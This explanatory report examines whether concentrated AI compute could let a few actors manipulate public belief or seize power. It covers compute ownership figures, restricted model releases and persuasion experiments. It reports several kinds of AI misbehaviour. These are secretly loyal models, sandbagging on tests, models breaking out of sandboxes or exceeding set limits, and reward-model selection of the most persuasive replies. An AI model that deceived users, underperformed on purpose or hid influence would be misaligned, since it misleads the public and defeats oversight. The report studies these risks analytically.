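# Unequal access to frontier AI compute and the power to manipulate public belief

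## What unequal access and manipulation of public belief mean

Advanced artificial intelligence (AI) requires large amounts of specialised computer hardware, and a few companies and governments control most of it. The developers among them build the most capable AI systems and often use a new system internally for months before the public can. Since about 2020, researchers who study the risks of AI have asked whether this unequal access could give these companies and governments unusual power to shape what a population believes, and whether a small group could use that power to take control of a state.

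### Compute, models and access

Compute is the computing power used to train and run AI systems. People measure it in arithmetic operations (FLOP), number of chips, or the electrical power a data centre draws. Training uses compute to produce a model, a very large set of numbers called parameters that determine how it responds to an input. Running the model takes more compute each time someone asks it a question. The amount of this inference compute available limits how many copies of the model can work at once and how long each can spend on an answer.

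Two organisations can therefore have the same model and still be very unequal, because one may be able to pay for a thousand conversations at a time and the other for ten million. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report on how a small group might seize a state, notes that sharing a model still leaves a gap if only a few actors control the inference compute needed for its best performance.

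A frontier system is one at or near the highest general capability that exists at the time, whether or not its developer has released it. After a model has learned from its main body of data, developers use further training, called post-training, to shape how it behaves and what it is good at. One method uses a second model, called a reward model, to score candidate answers, and trains the first model towards answers with high scores. The score can represent politeness, accuracy, or how far an answer is likely to change a listener's mind.

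Most public versions of frontier systems refuse some requests. A guardrail-free model, which developers also call "helpful-only", follows instructions without refusing. In 2025 Forethought described a pattern in which AI company employees could use such models, while the public got a more restricted version some months later.

An open-weight model is one whose developer has published its parameters. Anyone with enough hardware can run and modify it, and further training can remove its refusals. Publishing the parameters makes access to the software more equal but doesn't change who has the hardware. *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration* (Stead and Hobbs, 2026) therefore treats unequal access to software and to hardware as separate ways in which AI can favour a few actors. The extreme case is exclusive access, where one person or a small group can use AI capabilities much stronger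 than those available to anyone else.

### Manipulation and persuasion

Public epistemics refers to the ways a population forms, checks and shares beliefs about public matters. These include the news media, experts, search tools and, increasingly, AI assistants. Candidates, charities and governments all try to influence belief through these channels, and a democracy could not work if they stopped. Anyone who objects to AI influence therefore has to specify which kind of influence they object to.

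Philosophers usually distinguish manipulation from rational persuasion, which offers reasons, and from coercion, which uses force or threats. They agree on little else. In *The Ethics of Manipulation* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2018, revised March 2026), Robert Noggle sorts most accounts into three families and identifies problems with each.

The first family of definitions treats manipulation as influence that bypasses reason. Taken literally, this covers only things like hypnosis, or subliminal advertising as popularly imagined. Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum offer a more usable version, in which manipulation is hidden influence that the target isn't aware of and couldn't easily become aware of. But this excludes a teenager who openly nags a parent for a new phone, which most people would call manipulative.

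In trickery accounts, manipulation means getting someone to adopt a faulty mental state, such as a false belief, an unwarranted emotion, or attention to something less important than what they overlook. Iago's treatment of Othello fits these accounts well, but nagging and peer pressure again fit badly. Both fit the remaining family of accounts, in which manipulation is pressure short of coercion, but that family explains little about deceit.

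Some philosophers define manipulation as influence through either trickery or pressure. Shlomo Cohen doubts that any strict definition can succeed, and argues that clear cases of manipulation shade gradually into clear cases of other kinds of influence. Anne Barnhill argues that for many applied questions, agreeing on a definition matters less than identifying the feature of an influence that people object to and asking whether that feature is a problem.

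Misleading and concealment are what people object to when an AI system talks to millions about public affairs. A working definition can therefore treat manipulation as influence that works by misleading people or bypassing their judgement, and persuasion as influence that works through reasons people could inspect and endorse. This leaves out nagging and guilt trips, although a companion chatbot could certainly use both. It also starts from belief, whereas *Manipulation in Politics* (Noggle, 2021) starts from getting people to do something they were not initially inclined to do. In politics, changing what people believe is usually a way to change what they do, since they vote, protest or obey partly because of their beliefs.

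One case is difficult for the definition. Suppose a city is about to vote on a new tram line, and a resident asks an AI assistant whether the line is a good idea. Twenty equally important facts bear on the question, ten on each side. The assistant gives only the ten in favour, and the resident votes yes. A fact-checker would find no errors in the answer, because each fact is accurate and sourced.

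The resident still comes away falsely believing that the evidence points one way. *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics* (2024), a paper on persuasion and deception by language models, describes a broad definition of AI deception that would cover this case, under which a system deceives if its outputs are false or lead to false beliefs in others, whether or not it intends to mislead. This definition avoids the question of whether a chatbot has intentions, but it also counts accidents as deception, because a careless reader can misunderstand a careful answer.

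Trickery accounts reach a similar verdict because the answer draws the resident's attention away from ten facts that matter just as much. These accounts disagree about what the manipulator must know. Claudia Mills requires the manipulator to know that the reasons are bad, which would exclude an honest tram enthusiast who sincerely thinks the ten favourable facts settle the matter. Michael Klenk requires only that the influencer disregard whether the method reveals real reasons to the target. Klenk's account fits a chatbot trained on a reward model for changing minds, because such training favours whatever best persuades the listener, whether or not it is a good reason.

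A defender of the assistant can reply that any answer has to leave out some facts and put others first. People defend "nudges", such as putting healthy food at eye level in a cafeteria, in the same way. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry counters this kind of defence with an example. Passengers on a packed underground train will bump into one another whatever they do, but that does not excuse a man who deliberately bumps his rival for a job out of the door as it closes.

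Whether this is manipulation seems to depend on what the resident knows about the speaker. If the same ten facts arrive in a leaflet with the tram campaign's name on it, that is persuasion, even if one-sided, because the resident can discount them and look for the other side. When they come from an assistant that passes for neutral, the resident has no cue to look, and presenting them amounts to manipulation. Forethought proposed a rule along these lines for model specs, the documents in which developers state how their AI systems are meant to behave. Under its proposal, a spec should contain no provisions for subtly influencing users in ways unknown to them, it should require the system to be truthful and non-misleading, and users should always be able to read it.

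A label on the chatbot does little good, though, if the other ten facts have dropped out of every source the resident can reach. A transcript alone will often not show which side of the line an answer is on, because identical words can fall on either side. Experiments usually measure the persuasive effect, which is the difference in average opinion between people exposed to an attempt at persuasion and a control group, in percentage points on a scale from 0 to 100. This measure does not settle the question either, because an honest argument and a misleading one can both score five points.

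### Power, coups and backsliding

Stead and Hobbs, adapting the sociologist Max Weber, define power as an actor's ability to secure the outcomes it favours, even when others resist. They define extreme AI-driven power concentration by three conditions: (1) AI enables a single actor or a small group to acquire power, (2) that actor or group uses the power to severely disempower a majority of people, and (3) the disempowerment becomes entrenched, so that nobody can meaningfully contest or reverse it. The third condition excludes a government that lies to the public throughout its term but then loses an election.

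In this scheme, influence over belief is a kind of power that an actor might acquire, like economic, political and military power. It is also a way of disempowering people, which Stead and Hobbs call "epistemic and ideological disempowerment". They mean that whoever controls the information that reaches people through AI can shape what those people know and believe, through censorship, disinformation, manipulation, persuasion or the choice of what to show. They add that unequal access to AI-powered analysis could by itself give some people a knowledge advantage over others, even if nobody lies.

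A coup is a seizure of state power by military or other elites who use force or the threat of force. According to Forethought, more than 200 coups succeeded between 1950 and 2010. Backsliding is slower. People who already hold office remove the checks on their own power step by step, sometimes until they can dissolve the legislature and rule alone, which is an executive coup. As Hadshar points out in *Extreme power concentration*, mature democracies have almost no history of coups. Democracies do sometimes backslide all the way to dictatorship, but this is also rare.

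Both are illegitimate seizures of power, meaning that a group takes or keeps control of a state by breaking its constitutional rules or disabling the institutions that could remove the group. An AI-enabled coup is an illegitimate seizure of power by a small group that uses advanced AI to do work that once needed many human supporters.

Persuasion makes the boundary between legitimate and illegitimate power hard to draw. A party that wins an election because its AI-written campaign was better has broken no rule, and its power is legitimate if voters can still remove it. It begins to backslide when it uses its majority to capture the electoral commission. An election won by mass manipulation, with every ballot counted correctly, falls between these two cases. Medical ethicists widely hold that manipulation undermines a patient's consent to treatment. If the same is true of voters, the legitimacy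 of the result is in doubt even though the procedure was sound.

### Where the worry came from

The discussion began on internet forums, where Wei Dai imagined a system that would take any conclusion and a target audience and return the most convincing arguments for that conclusion. *Persuasion Tools* (Kokotajlo, 2020), which Kokotajlo labelled speculation, took up the idea. He expected such tools to improve gradually and defences to improve with them, so that society's collective ability to work out what is true would get worse, though not massively. He reasoned that if every ideology had equally good tools, the balance between them might not change, but that in practice the tools would spread unevenly and leave the world with fewer and more powerful ideologies.

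Barnes (2021), in *Risks from AI persuasion*, was similarly cautious. She was unsure whether persuasion was a separate threat or one example of the wider difficulty of getting AI systems to do what their designers intend. She doubted that short exchanges with an untrusted stranger could change people's actions much, because humans should have evolved to resist that. She worried more about long relationships, since friends and partners probably influence people's views far more than strangers do. An AI companion or assistant could come to play a similar role in a person's life while someone else controls its opinions. Even so, she put the risk from persuasion at roughly a tenth of the risk from AI systems that pursue their own goals.

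Both essays were mainly about ideologies that harden and spread. The Forethought report of April 2025 instead considers a small group that takes over a state, and lists persuasion with weapons development, strategic planning and cyber offence among the AI capabilities that could help it. The report is about AI that surpasses the best human experts, and says it is uncertain how large an advantage AI would have over humans in persuasion and strategy. Hadshar, writing for the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, names "epistemic interference" as one of three routes to extreme concentration of power, along with power grabs and economic forces. She means the erosion of most people's ability to understand what is happening and to coordinate in their own interests. This is a weaker condition than mass conversion, since a public that is only confused or divided may also fail to resist. The experts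 she consulted disagreed about which route matters most.

### The argument in five premises

Put together, these concerns form an argument with five premises.

1. A few actors have much better AI than everyone else, or much more of it.
2. This advantage makes them better at changing people's minds.
3. The advantage shows in public opinion, and rivals do not cancel it.
4. Those who control widely used AI systems can steer what users believe without the users noticing.
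5. Control over belief helps a small group to seize power illegitimately.

The premises can fail separately. A company might own most of the world's chips but find that a system running on a laptop persuades almost as well, in which case the first premise holds and the second fails. The third fails if a system can persuade people in every laboratory test but changes no election result, because few people choose to listen to it or because the other side has one too.

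The fourth premise does not depend on the second. The assistant in the tram example could mislead the resident without being unusually persuasive, as long as the resident trusted it and it had a hidden instruction about which facts to mention. Such an instruction could come from a secret loyalty, a disposition to serve one person or group while appearing to serve users or the law. The argument therefore includes two ways to control belief, better persuasion and control of a trusted channel, and an objection to the first may not apply to the second. Both depend on the fifth premise, which is a claim about politics as much as about AI. Soldiers, courts and officials may block a group that has won over the public, and some groups have taken power without winning over the public.

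## Who has the best AI systems and the most compute

A few companies or governments could have much better AI than everyone else, or much more of it, in at least five ways. An organisation can have one of these advantages without the others, and a policy that removes one may not affect the rest.

### Five kinds of inequality

The simplest inequality is in access to the model itself. In spring 2026 Anthropic, a leading AI developer, decided that its new system Claude Mythos Preview was too dangerous for public release. Only Anthropic's staff and a small set of customers and partners it chose could use the model. Everyone else had to use weaker models.

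People with access to the same underlying model can face different refusals. In November 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 to the public and Claude Mythos 5.2 to approved organisations. Both use the same underlying model, as Help Net Security reported in *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). If a hospital's security team asks Fable to write an exploit for a flaw in the hospital's network, a filter blocks the request and an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead. A team with access to Mythos can get help with this kind of work.

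Access to inference compute can also be unequal. TechRadar's *‘It feels like working with another staff-level engineer’* describes an Anthropic engineer who asked Fable 5.2 to design a prototype operating system. Over eight days, more than 1,000 agents (AI systems that carry out tasks with little supervision) wrote, tested and reviewed the code. Anyone can use Fable 5.2, but few customers could pay for a thousand agents for a week.

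A developer can also post-train its model towards any goal, including changing people's minds, but most of its customers can't. Sharp, Bilgin and colleagues (2025), in *Agentic Inequality*, point out that people who use a model on the developer's servers may be unable to adapt its parameters to their own data, and may have little control over updates. Users can adapt an open-weight model themselves if they have enough compute and engineering skill. A national political party could probably train one on its own canvassing records, but a residents' association probably couldn't.

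Knowledge of what AI systems can do is also unequal. Three outside bodies, including the UK AI Security Institute, tested the model behind Fable 5.2 before its release, so they learned about its abilities before the public did, and Anthropic's staff knew even earlier. Forethought noted in April 2025 that no rule required developers to disclose the capabilities of models they used only internally. People can't prepare for such models if they don't know they exist. Anthropic's own knowledge is incomplete too. Suspicion of being tested appeared more often in the outputs of both 5.2 models than in those of other recent Claude models, and Help Net Security reports that Anthropic finds their behaviour in real use harder to predict as a result.

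Sharp and colleagues group such differences under availability, quality and quantity. Availability covers whether anyone offers a person an agent, and whether that person can afford it and has the skills and language to use it. Quality includes intelligence, speed, reliability, temperament and the tools and databases an agent can use. Quantity is the number of agents someone can run. In this scheme, guardrails and post-training mostly affect quality, while inference compute affects quantity and speed. The scheme has no separate category for knowledge of what others' systems can do, which matters more for coups than for consumer markets.

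### Equal access to a model, unequal power

Forethought recommends giving the public access to AI with strong general abilities in strategy and persuasion wherever possible, so that nobody gains a decisive edge from those abilities. But public access does not remove the edge if inference compute stays concentrated.

Suppose a government and an opposition party subscribe to the same model at the same price, a month before a referendum on a long constitutional amendment. The government runs 1,000 agents for eight days to look for clauses that voters might dislike, draft a reply to every objection and test the wording on simulated voters. The opposition can afford only ten agents, which would need 800 days to do as much work at the same rate. An official who checked only whether both sides had the model would miss this difference.

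The hundred-to-one ratio overstates the difference in power, though. Sharp and colleagues cite research in which adding agents improved results, especially on hard tasks, but also research in which the returns fell sharply because similar agents produced overlapping work. Several weaker agents can sometimes outperform one stronger agent if they differ enough from each other. The opposition's ten agents might well find the worst clauses in the first afternoon. Experiments are needed to test whether extra compute would also make the government's arguments more persuasive.

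Sharp and colleagues also acknowledge that agents could make politics more equal. A group of neighbours could use a few agents to draft a policy proposal and organise a campaign they could never have staffed, although a wealthy campaign could use swarms of them to flood a public consultation. *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* (2026) accepts early evidence that people with weaker agents predictably lose out in negotiations, but leaves open whether this is worse than existing inequality. It argues that agents could greatly reduce the power online platforms now hold over their users. Wealthy campaigns could already hire more pollsters and speechwriters than poor ones, so unequal access to agents should be compared with that inequality.

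### Who owns the chips and who uses them

The best public estimates of compute come from the research organisation Epoch AI. It converts different chips into a common unit, the H100-equivalent, based on how many 8-bit operations each can perform per second compared with Nvidia's H100 chip. By this measure, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) puts Google's share alone at about a quarter, or 5 million H100-equivalents, mostly in chips Google designed itself.

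Stead and Hobbs say that just three companies (Amazon, Microsoft and Google) control over two-thirds of global AI compute, but Epoch AI's estimates contradict this. Meta owns roughly 10% of the world total, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). Subtracting that from the five companies' combined 71% leaves about 61% for Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Oracle, so the first three would fall short of two-thirds even if Oracle owned nothing. Stead and Hobbs may have the number of companies wrong, because Epoch AI has also given a figure of about two-thirds for all five together.

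All five companies are American. Chinese companies own just over 5% of the total, less than any one of the largest US owners, and Epoch AI finds that their share has been falling. The estimate leaves out smuggled chips and computing that Chinese companies rent abroad. One very uncertain outside estimate puts smuggling in 2024 at over 100,000 chips, which is small compared with the world total of around 20 million H100-equivalents. The figures count chips by the owner's home country, so they don't show where the chips are or which government could seize them.

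Chip ownership doesn't show how much compute a company uses to develop and run frontier AI. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little hardware and rent nearly all of it from cloud companies. Google and Meta own huge numbers of chips but use much of that hardware to rank posts and adverts, and Google also rents chips to other companies. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) therefore estimates separately how much compute five frontier developers used for research, training and inference in December 2025.

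| Developer | Median estimate (H100-equivalents) | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million |

Some of these estimates are based on weak evidence. Epoch AI estimated OpenAI's chips from the total electrical power that OpenAI disclosed. The main source for Anthropic, according to Epoch's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026), is a memo in which OpenAI, a competitor, told investors how much power it thought Anthropic had. The memo implies that Anthropic had about three-quarters of OpenAI's capacity, but Anthropic's reported spending on cloud computing in 2025 was only about 42% of OpenAI's.

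The medians for the five developers add up to about 6.1 million H100-equivalents. Because new chips take time to install, Epoch thinks only about 16 million H100-equivalents were running at the end of 2025. That would give the five developers about 38% of the total. No developer comes close to a majority. Recommendation systems, image generators, smaller developers and people running open-weight models use much of the rest.

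A developer's leaders couldn't easily use all of this compute for their own purposes either. OpenAI divided its compute in 2025 about evenly between research and serving around a billion users, so diverting a large share would slow one or the other, though diverting a small share might go unnoticed. One per cent of OpenAI's compute is about 17,000 H100-equivalents. Renting that much would cost an outsider around $800,000 a day at roughly $2 an hour each, which is Epoch's estimate of what Anthropic paid in 2024.

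### How far behind everyone else is

The gap in model quality is much narrower than the gap in hardware. Since January 2026, the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months, or 8 points, on the Epoch AI Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score. OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5 are about as far apart.

An open model that lags closed models by four months can still score well below the best of them. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (2026), which uses a different index, measures the lag by finding the earliest date on which a closed model reached each open model's score. In June 2026 the open-weight model GLM-5.2 scored 51, which matched a closed model from 3.4 months earlier. By then Claude Fable 5, the best model on the market, had reached 60, nine points higher.

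The lag is also longer in some fields. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an October 2026 finding of six to seven months for cyber capabilities, and one of about seven months for a test in which models reason from photographs of half-built furniture. *How far behind are open models* compared results on public and private tests and concluded that the gap is almost twice as large as public tests suggest. If that is right, the true average could be closer to eight months. But it also warns that the companies hosting open models sometimes run them badly, which would make the gap look bigger than it is. None of these figures measures persuasion, where the gap could be smaller or larger.

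These lags are measured from released models. A developer's staff can use a model before its release, which puts them further ahead by the length of that delay. Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview in spring 2026 and had the closely related Fable 5 on the market by mid-June, which fits the delay of some months that Forethought described. Someone who depends on open weights is behind the developer's staff by both delays combined, perhaps half a year or more. Forethought worries that if AI begins to speed up AI research, a lag of the same length will mean a much larger difference in ability.

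### Restricted releases in 2026

Mythos Preview was unusually good at finding and exploiting flaws in software. Anthropic's Project Glasswing gave some organisations access to the model for defensive work, so that they could repair their systems before attackers had similar tools. Anthropic chose these partners by its own criteria, and they included Apple, Google, Amazon's cloud business and the bank JPMorgan Chase.

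Access has widened since then. Anthropic described one extension in *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders*. In September 2026 it began selling Fable 5.1 to everyone but limited Mythos 5.1 to what *Introducing Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1* (2026) calls trusted access programmes, for work in cybersecurity and the life sciences. The November release kept this arrangement but loosened it. Early tests recorded about 55% fewer blocked requests with Fable 5.2 than with Fable 5.1. Corporate customers outside the programmes can also use Mythos 5.2 indirectly, through a product that scans their code for flaws. On 30 November Anthropic's *Verified U.S. public sector cyber defenders can now find and fix hidden* (2026) announced that approved security teams in US public bodies could use Mythos 5.2 on Amazon's cloud service for government work.

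OpenAI made a similar split with GPT-6 Astra, which it began to release on 3 September 2026. The public version refuses advanced cyber requests, and a small group of testers gets the full capabilities. Some systems don't reach the public at all. Later in September, the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had shelved the October release of a successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, after the model did not reliably stay within its set limits in internal tests.

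These restrictions apply to hacking and biology, so they are limited evidence about persuasion. Fable and Mythos are the same model, and the published differences between them don't concern political argument. A campaign that pays for Fable 5.2 probably gets about the same ability to argue as an approved Mythos user. But guardrail-free versions inside a company would also help deceive or manipulate people in ways that the public versions refuse to.

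In 2026, Anthropic and the US Department of War fell out over the terms on which the department could use Anthropic's models. Stead and Hobbs call the dispute a "warning shot" for how the risks of concentrated power will materialise. Either outcome of such a dispute can pose a problem, since it leaves a private company deciding what an elected government may do with a frontier system or lets officials use the system in ways its developer wanted to rule out.

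Governments may also restrict each other's access. Sharp and colleagues suggest that states could keep the best agents at home and allow exports only of versions with weaker planning or less autonomy, much as the United States already restricts exports of advanced chips.

### Why access may narrow

Forethought expects the inequality to grow, both between AI developers and within them. It expects fewer developers partly because of cost, citing an estimate that the largest training run would cost over a billion dollars by the start of 2027 and noting that data centres could cost hundreds of billions. Building a frontier system requires a huge upfront investment, while serving each extra customer costs little, and markets with this cost structure tend towards monopoly.

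AI that does AI research could then turn a small lead into a large one, because the first developer to automate its research might use each improved system to build the next one faster. A government could also create a large lead deliberately by merging developers, whether to pool their chips or to keep systems away from terrorists and foreign rivals. Members of a US congressional commission had already called for a national project modelled on the Manhattan Project. A developer or state that was well ahead could protect its lead by buying up chips, sabotaging competitors, or lobbying for rules that hold them back.

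Forethought expects dangerous capabilities to become off limits even to most employees of the companies that develop them. Chief executives might exempt themselves, for instance by arguing that monitoring slows them down or creates legal risk. Heads of state could demand access on grounds of national security. Senior people also influence where compute goes and could send more of it to their own projects.

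Researchers currently need access to powerful models to do their jobs. If AI systems replaced them, that reason for sharing access would disappear, and many of the people who might notice an abuse would be gone. A few leaders might then direct a very large AI workforce. Forethought estimates that by 2030 an AI company could run millions or billions of copies of a human-level system if each copy used no more computation than a human brain. Leaders could hide how good their systems were by instructing a model secretly loyal to them to do badly on tests.

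OpenAI planned to spend about $50 billion on compute in 2026, three times as much as in 2025, and Epoch AI expects total investment in AI chips and data centres to approach $1 trillion a year. Anthropic now rents all of Colossus 1, a data centre that xAI had built for its own models, as part of a deal worth up to $15 billion a year. In October, Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* reported that OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents, valued at customer prices, had recently been doubling about every month. This shows heavy use of AI in AI research but not how much faster the research goes, and the researchers still have their jobs.

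Epoch also considered a scenario in which OpenAI and Anthropic together start with 20% of the world's AI compute and quadruple their compute every year, as OpenAI did in 2024 and 2025, while the world total triples. Their share would double in two and a half years and reach about 80% within five. Epoch presents this as an illustration and doubts that such growth could last without enormous changes in the economy.

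### Evidence that AI is spreading

No developer is clearly ahead. OpenAI's and Google DeepMind's estimated ranges overlap almost entirely, and Anthropic's overlaps with both. Forethought wrote in April 2025 that only three companies had ever led on one difficult science test. Since then, Meta has spent heavily to catch up. Because the race is close, each company has a commercial reason to release its best systems soon, which a single government project would not have.

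Chinese developers offer stronger evidence that skill can partly make up for hardware. Z.ai's GLM-5.3 leads the open-weight models on Epoch's cyber index, though Chinese companies own about a twentieth of the world's AI compute. The six leading Chinese AI companies earn about a tenth as much AI revenue as OpenAI and Anthropic combined. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) says that GLM-5.3 and another open model, Kimi K3, can do many of the coding and agent tasks behind Anthropic's rapid growth. Part of this catching up may come from distillation (training one model on another's outputs), which Anthropic says it has to defend against.

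Prices for finished models have fallen too. Fable 5.1 cost an estimated 25% less than Fable 5 for typical work, and Fable 5.2 cost about 20% less per token (a short piece of text) than Fable 5.1. These lower prices help large buyers at least as much as small ones. Anthropic also sells a mode that runs up to two and a half times as fast at double the price. But the cost of renting chips rose by about 30% in early 2026, which makes it harder for anyone without a data centre to run an open-weight model on a large scale.

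As of late 2026, access to AI is much more unequal in amount than in quality. A few companies own most of the compute, and five developers use over a third of it. Other people can use the developers' models within months, though often in a version that refuses more requests. A persuasion advantage that came only from a better model might therefore not last a year, while one that came from running more copies could last much longer.

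Several developments would show that the gap is widening:

- The lag of open-weight models grows well beyond four months, or beyond 8 points on Epoch's index.
- OpenAI and Anthropic's share of running compute, which Epoch put at 15–20% at the end of 2025, climbs steeply.
- One developer's compute moves clearly outside the estimated range of its nearest rival.
- Developers wait longer between first using a model internally and letting outsiders test or buy it.
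- Restrictions now confined to hacking and biology extend to strategy and persuasion, while insiders keep full access.

Outsiders can follow most of these indicators with public data, but they can't easily count the people inside a company who may use a guardrail-free model without supervision. If that number fell from thousands to a handful, it would matter more to Forethought's argument than a change in any benchmark, and it could happen without any change to the company's products.

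## Does more compute make an AI more persuasive?

A developer with more compute than its rivals can use it for persuasion by training a larger model, post-training a model to change people's minds, or devoting more inference compute to each reply. Premise 2 is that such advantages make their holders better at changing minds. Researchers have tested this by having AI systems argue with tens of thousands of paid participants, mostly about politics, and measuring the persuasive effect in percentage points (pp).

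### Written messages

In spring 2024, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues had 24 language models write 720 messages of roughly 150 to 250 words on ten US political issues (*Evidence of a Log Scaling Law for Political Persuasion*, 2024). Each of 25,982 American adults read one of these messages, a message by a human researcher, or nothing, and then gave an opinion on the issue. The researchers gave all the open-weight base models the same post-training so that differences in it would not hide the effect of model size.

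A model of average size in this sample, with about 38 billion parameters, moved readers by 5.77pp. For a model with N parameters, the fitted line was:

persuasive effect ≈ 5.77 + 1.26 × ln(N / 38 billion)

Since ln 10 is about 2.3, ten times as many parameters add about 2.9 percentage points whatever the starting size. Under this log scaling law, going from 3 billion to 30 billion parameters brings the same gain as going from 300 billion to 3 trillion, although the second step costs far more. Size mattered even less in direct comparisons between individual models. Claude 3 Opus and GPT-4 Turbo, two of the most capable systems of the time, were not significantly more persuasive than Qwen1.5-7B, which has only 7 billion parameters. No model was significantly more persuasive than the human researchers.

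To find out why larger models had any advantage, Hackenburg and colleagues scored the messages for length, readability, and moral and emotional language. They also scored task completion, meaning whether a message was coherent, stayed on topic and argued for the assigned side. Only task completion predicted persuasion, and once they adjusted for it, model size no longer made a significant difference. The largest models already had full marks for task completion, so the researchers expected further scaling to add little. But they didn't test models trained to persuade, or conversations in which a model could respond to a reader's objections.

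### Conversations with 76,977 people

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, moved from studying messages to studying conversations. Between December 2024 and May 2025, they ran three studies with 29,560, 27,605 and 19,812 adults in the UK. Across the studies, 19 models argued over 707 political statements, which the researchers balanced between left and right.

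Each participant first rated their agreement with a statement on a scale from 0 to 100 and explained their view. People in the treatment group then exchanged messages with a model instructed to argue for a fixed position. They could leave after two turns and still be paid, but the average conversation lasted seven turns and nine minutes. Afterwards they rated the statement again. The control group had no persuasive conversation.

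The researchers also randomised which model people talked to, how it had been post-trained, whether it had personal information about them, and which of eight persuasion strategies its instructions described, so they could estimate how much each contributed. Participants came from an online recruitment site and did not exactly match the UK population, but weighting by age, sex and education did not materially change the results.

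Conversation was more persuasive than a single message. A 200-word message from OpenAI's GPT-4.5 moved opinion by 6.9 percentage points, and a conversation with the same model moved it 3.6 points more than the message did.

### Returns to training compute

Hackenburg and colleagues compared 17 models without special training in persuasion and ranked them by the estimated compute used in pre-training, the stage in which a model learns from its main body of data. The largest model, xAI's Grok-3, used an estimated 60,000-plus times as much compute as the smallest. Each tenfold increase in compute was associated with a gain of 1.59 percentage points in persuasive effect (95% interval: 1.07 to 2.13).

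This average mixes models that different companies had post-trained in different ways. Among the open-weight models that the researchers had post-trained identically, the gain was 1.83pp per tenfold increase, which is the best evidence that scale itself helps. Among models that companies such as OpenAI and xAI had post-trained, the researchers found no reliable relation (0.32pp, with an interval from −1.18 to 1.85). That interval is too wide to show that scale has stopped mattering for these models, but the slope was significantly flatter than for the identically trained ones.

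Some smaller commercial models were more persuasive than larger ones. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o moved opinion by 11.76 percentage points (pp), compared with 9.05pp for Grok-3, which used an estimated twelve times as much training compute. The August 2024 version of GPT-4o moved opinion by 8.62pp. In a direct comparison, the newer version was 3.50pp more persuasive than the older one, although both had the same estimated scale.

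OpenAI's post-training therefore seems to have added more persuasiveness than a hundredfold increase in compute would have. The fitted line predicts a gain of 1.59pp from ten times the compute of the frontier models of the time and 3.19pp from a hundred times. Matching the 3.50pp difference between the two versions through scale alone would take about 160 times the compute, if the line held that far. The researchers could not see what OpenAI had changed, so they can't say which part of the post-training caused the difference.

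Compute may still matter, because the measure counts only pre-training and leaves out the compute that companies used for post-training, which may also have been large. The result is evidence that owning the biggest model doesn't automatically mean having the most persuasive one.

### Spending inference compute on a better reply

The researchers also tried to make models more persuasive on purpose, in one case by training open-weight models to imitate about 9,000 of the most persuasive conversations from the first study. This increased persuasion by only 0.26 percentage points, which could easily be chance.

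The other method used a reward model and worked much better:

1. The researchers took 56,283 conversations in which people had rated their views before and after.
2. They trained a version of GPT-4o to read a conversation up to a given point and predict how far the person's opinion would shift.
3. At each turn of a new conversation, the arguing model wrote 12 candidate replies, or 20 in the last of the three studies.
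4. The reward model scored the candidates, and the participant saw only the one with the highest score.

This method makes a chatbot more persuasive by using more inference compute in each conversation. A reward model chooses among the chatbot's candidate replies, and the chatbot's own parameters don't change. Over seven turns, an ordinary chatbot writes seven replies. With this method it writes at least 84, and the reward model has to score all of them.

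Selection added 2.32pp to a baseline of 7.3pp for the two open-weight models tested. The smaller, Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, rose from about 6pp to about 9pp, matching or slightly exceeding the August 2024 version of GPT-4o, which took an estimated fifty times as much compute to train.

Commercial models gained far less, an average of 0.63 percentage points over a baseline of 9.8 points. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest this is because these models produce more uniform replies, which leaves the reward model less to choose from. They also think their method understates the possible gain, because all the candidate replies at a given turn followed the same persuasion strategy. A reward model that could also choose between strategies might do better.

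Each extra candidate reply would probably help less than the one before. Suppose the persuasiveness of the replies follows a bell curve and the reward model scores them perfectly. The best of 12 replies is then on average 1.6 standard deviations above the mean, and the best of 120 about 2.6. Ten times the inference compute would therefore raise the gain over an average reply by a little over half. A real reward model also makes errors, and having more candidates increases the chance that it gives the top score to a reply that doesn't deserve it.

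The University of Oxford's *Study reveals how conversational AI can exert influence over political beliefs* (2025) quotes Hackenburg as saying that people can fine-tune very small, widely available models to persuade as well as massive proprietary ones. The experiment supports a weaker claim. Fine-tuning the small model itself did almost nothing, and the gain came from adding a reward model built on GPT-4o, a much larger system that OpenAI controls. Someone could run the 8-billion-parameter model on a laptop, but not the reward model. An open-weight reward model might also work, but the researchers didn't test one.

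### Facts, personal data and accuracy

What a model said affected its persuasiveness more than the information it had about the participant. The most effective of the eight strategies told the model to present a lot of facts and evidence. Models with this instruction moved opinion by 10.60pp, compared with 8.34pp for models told only to be as persuasive as they could. Appeals to the participant's own moral values, a well-known technique among human campaigners, did worse than the basic instruction. So did deep canvassing, in which the persuader first draws out the other person's views at length.

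Conversations with more checkable claims also tended to be more persuasive. Across the strategies, each extra claim was associated with an increase in persuasion of about 0.30 percentage points. The number of claims accounted for 44% of the variation in persuasive effect across all conditions, and 75% among the commercial models.

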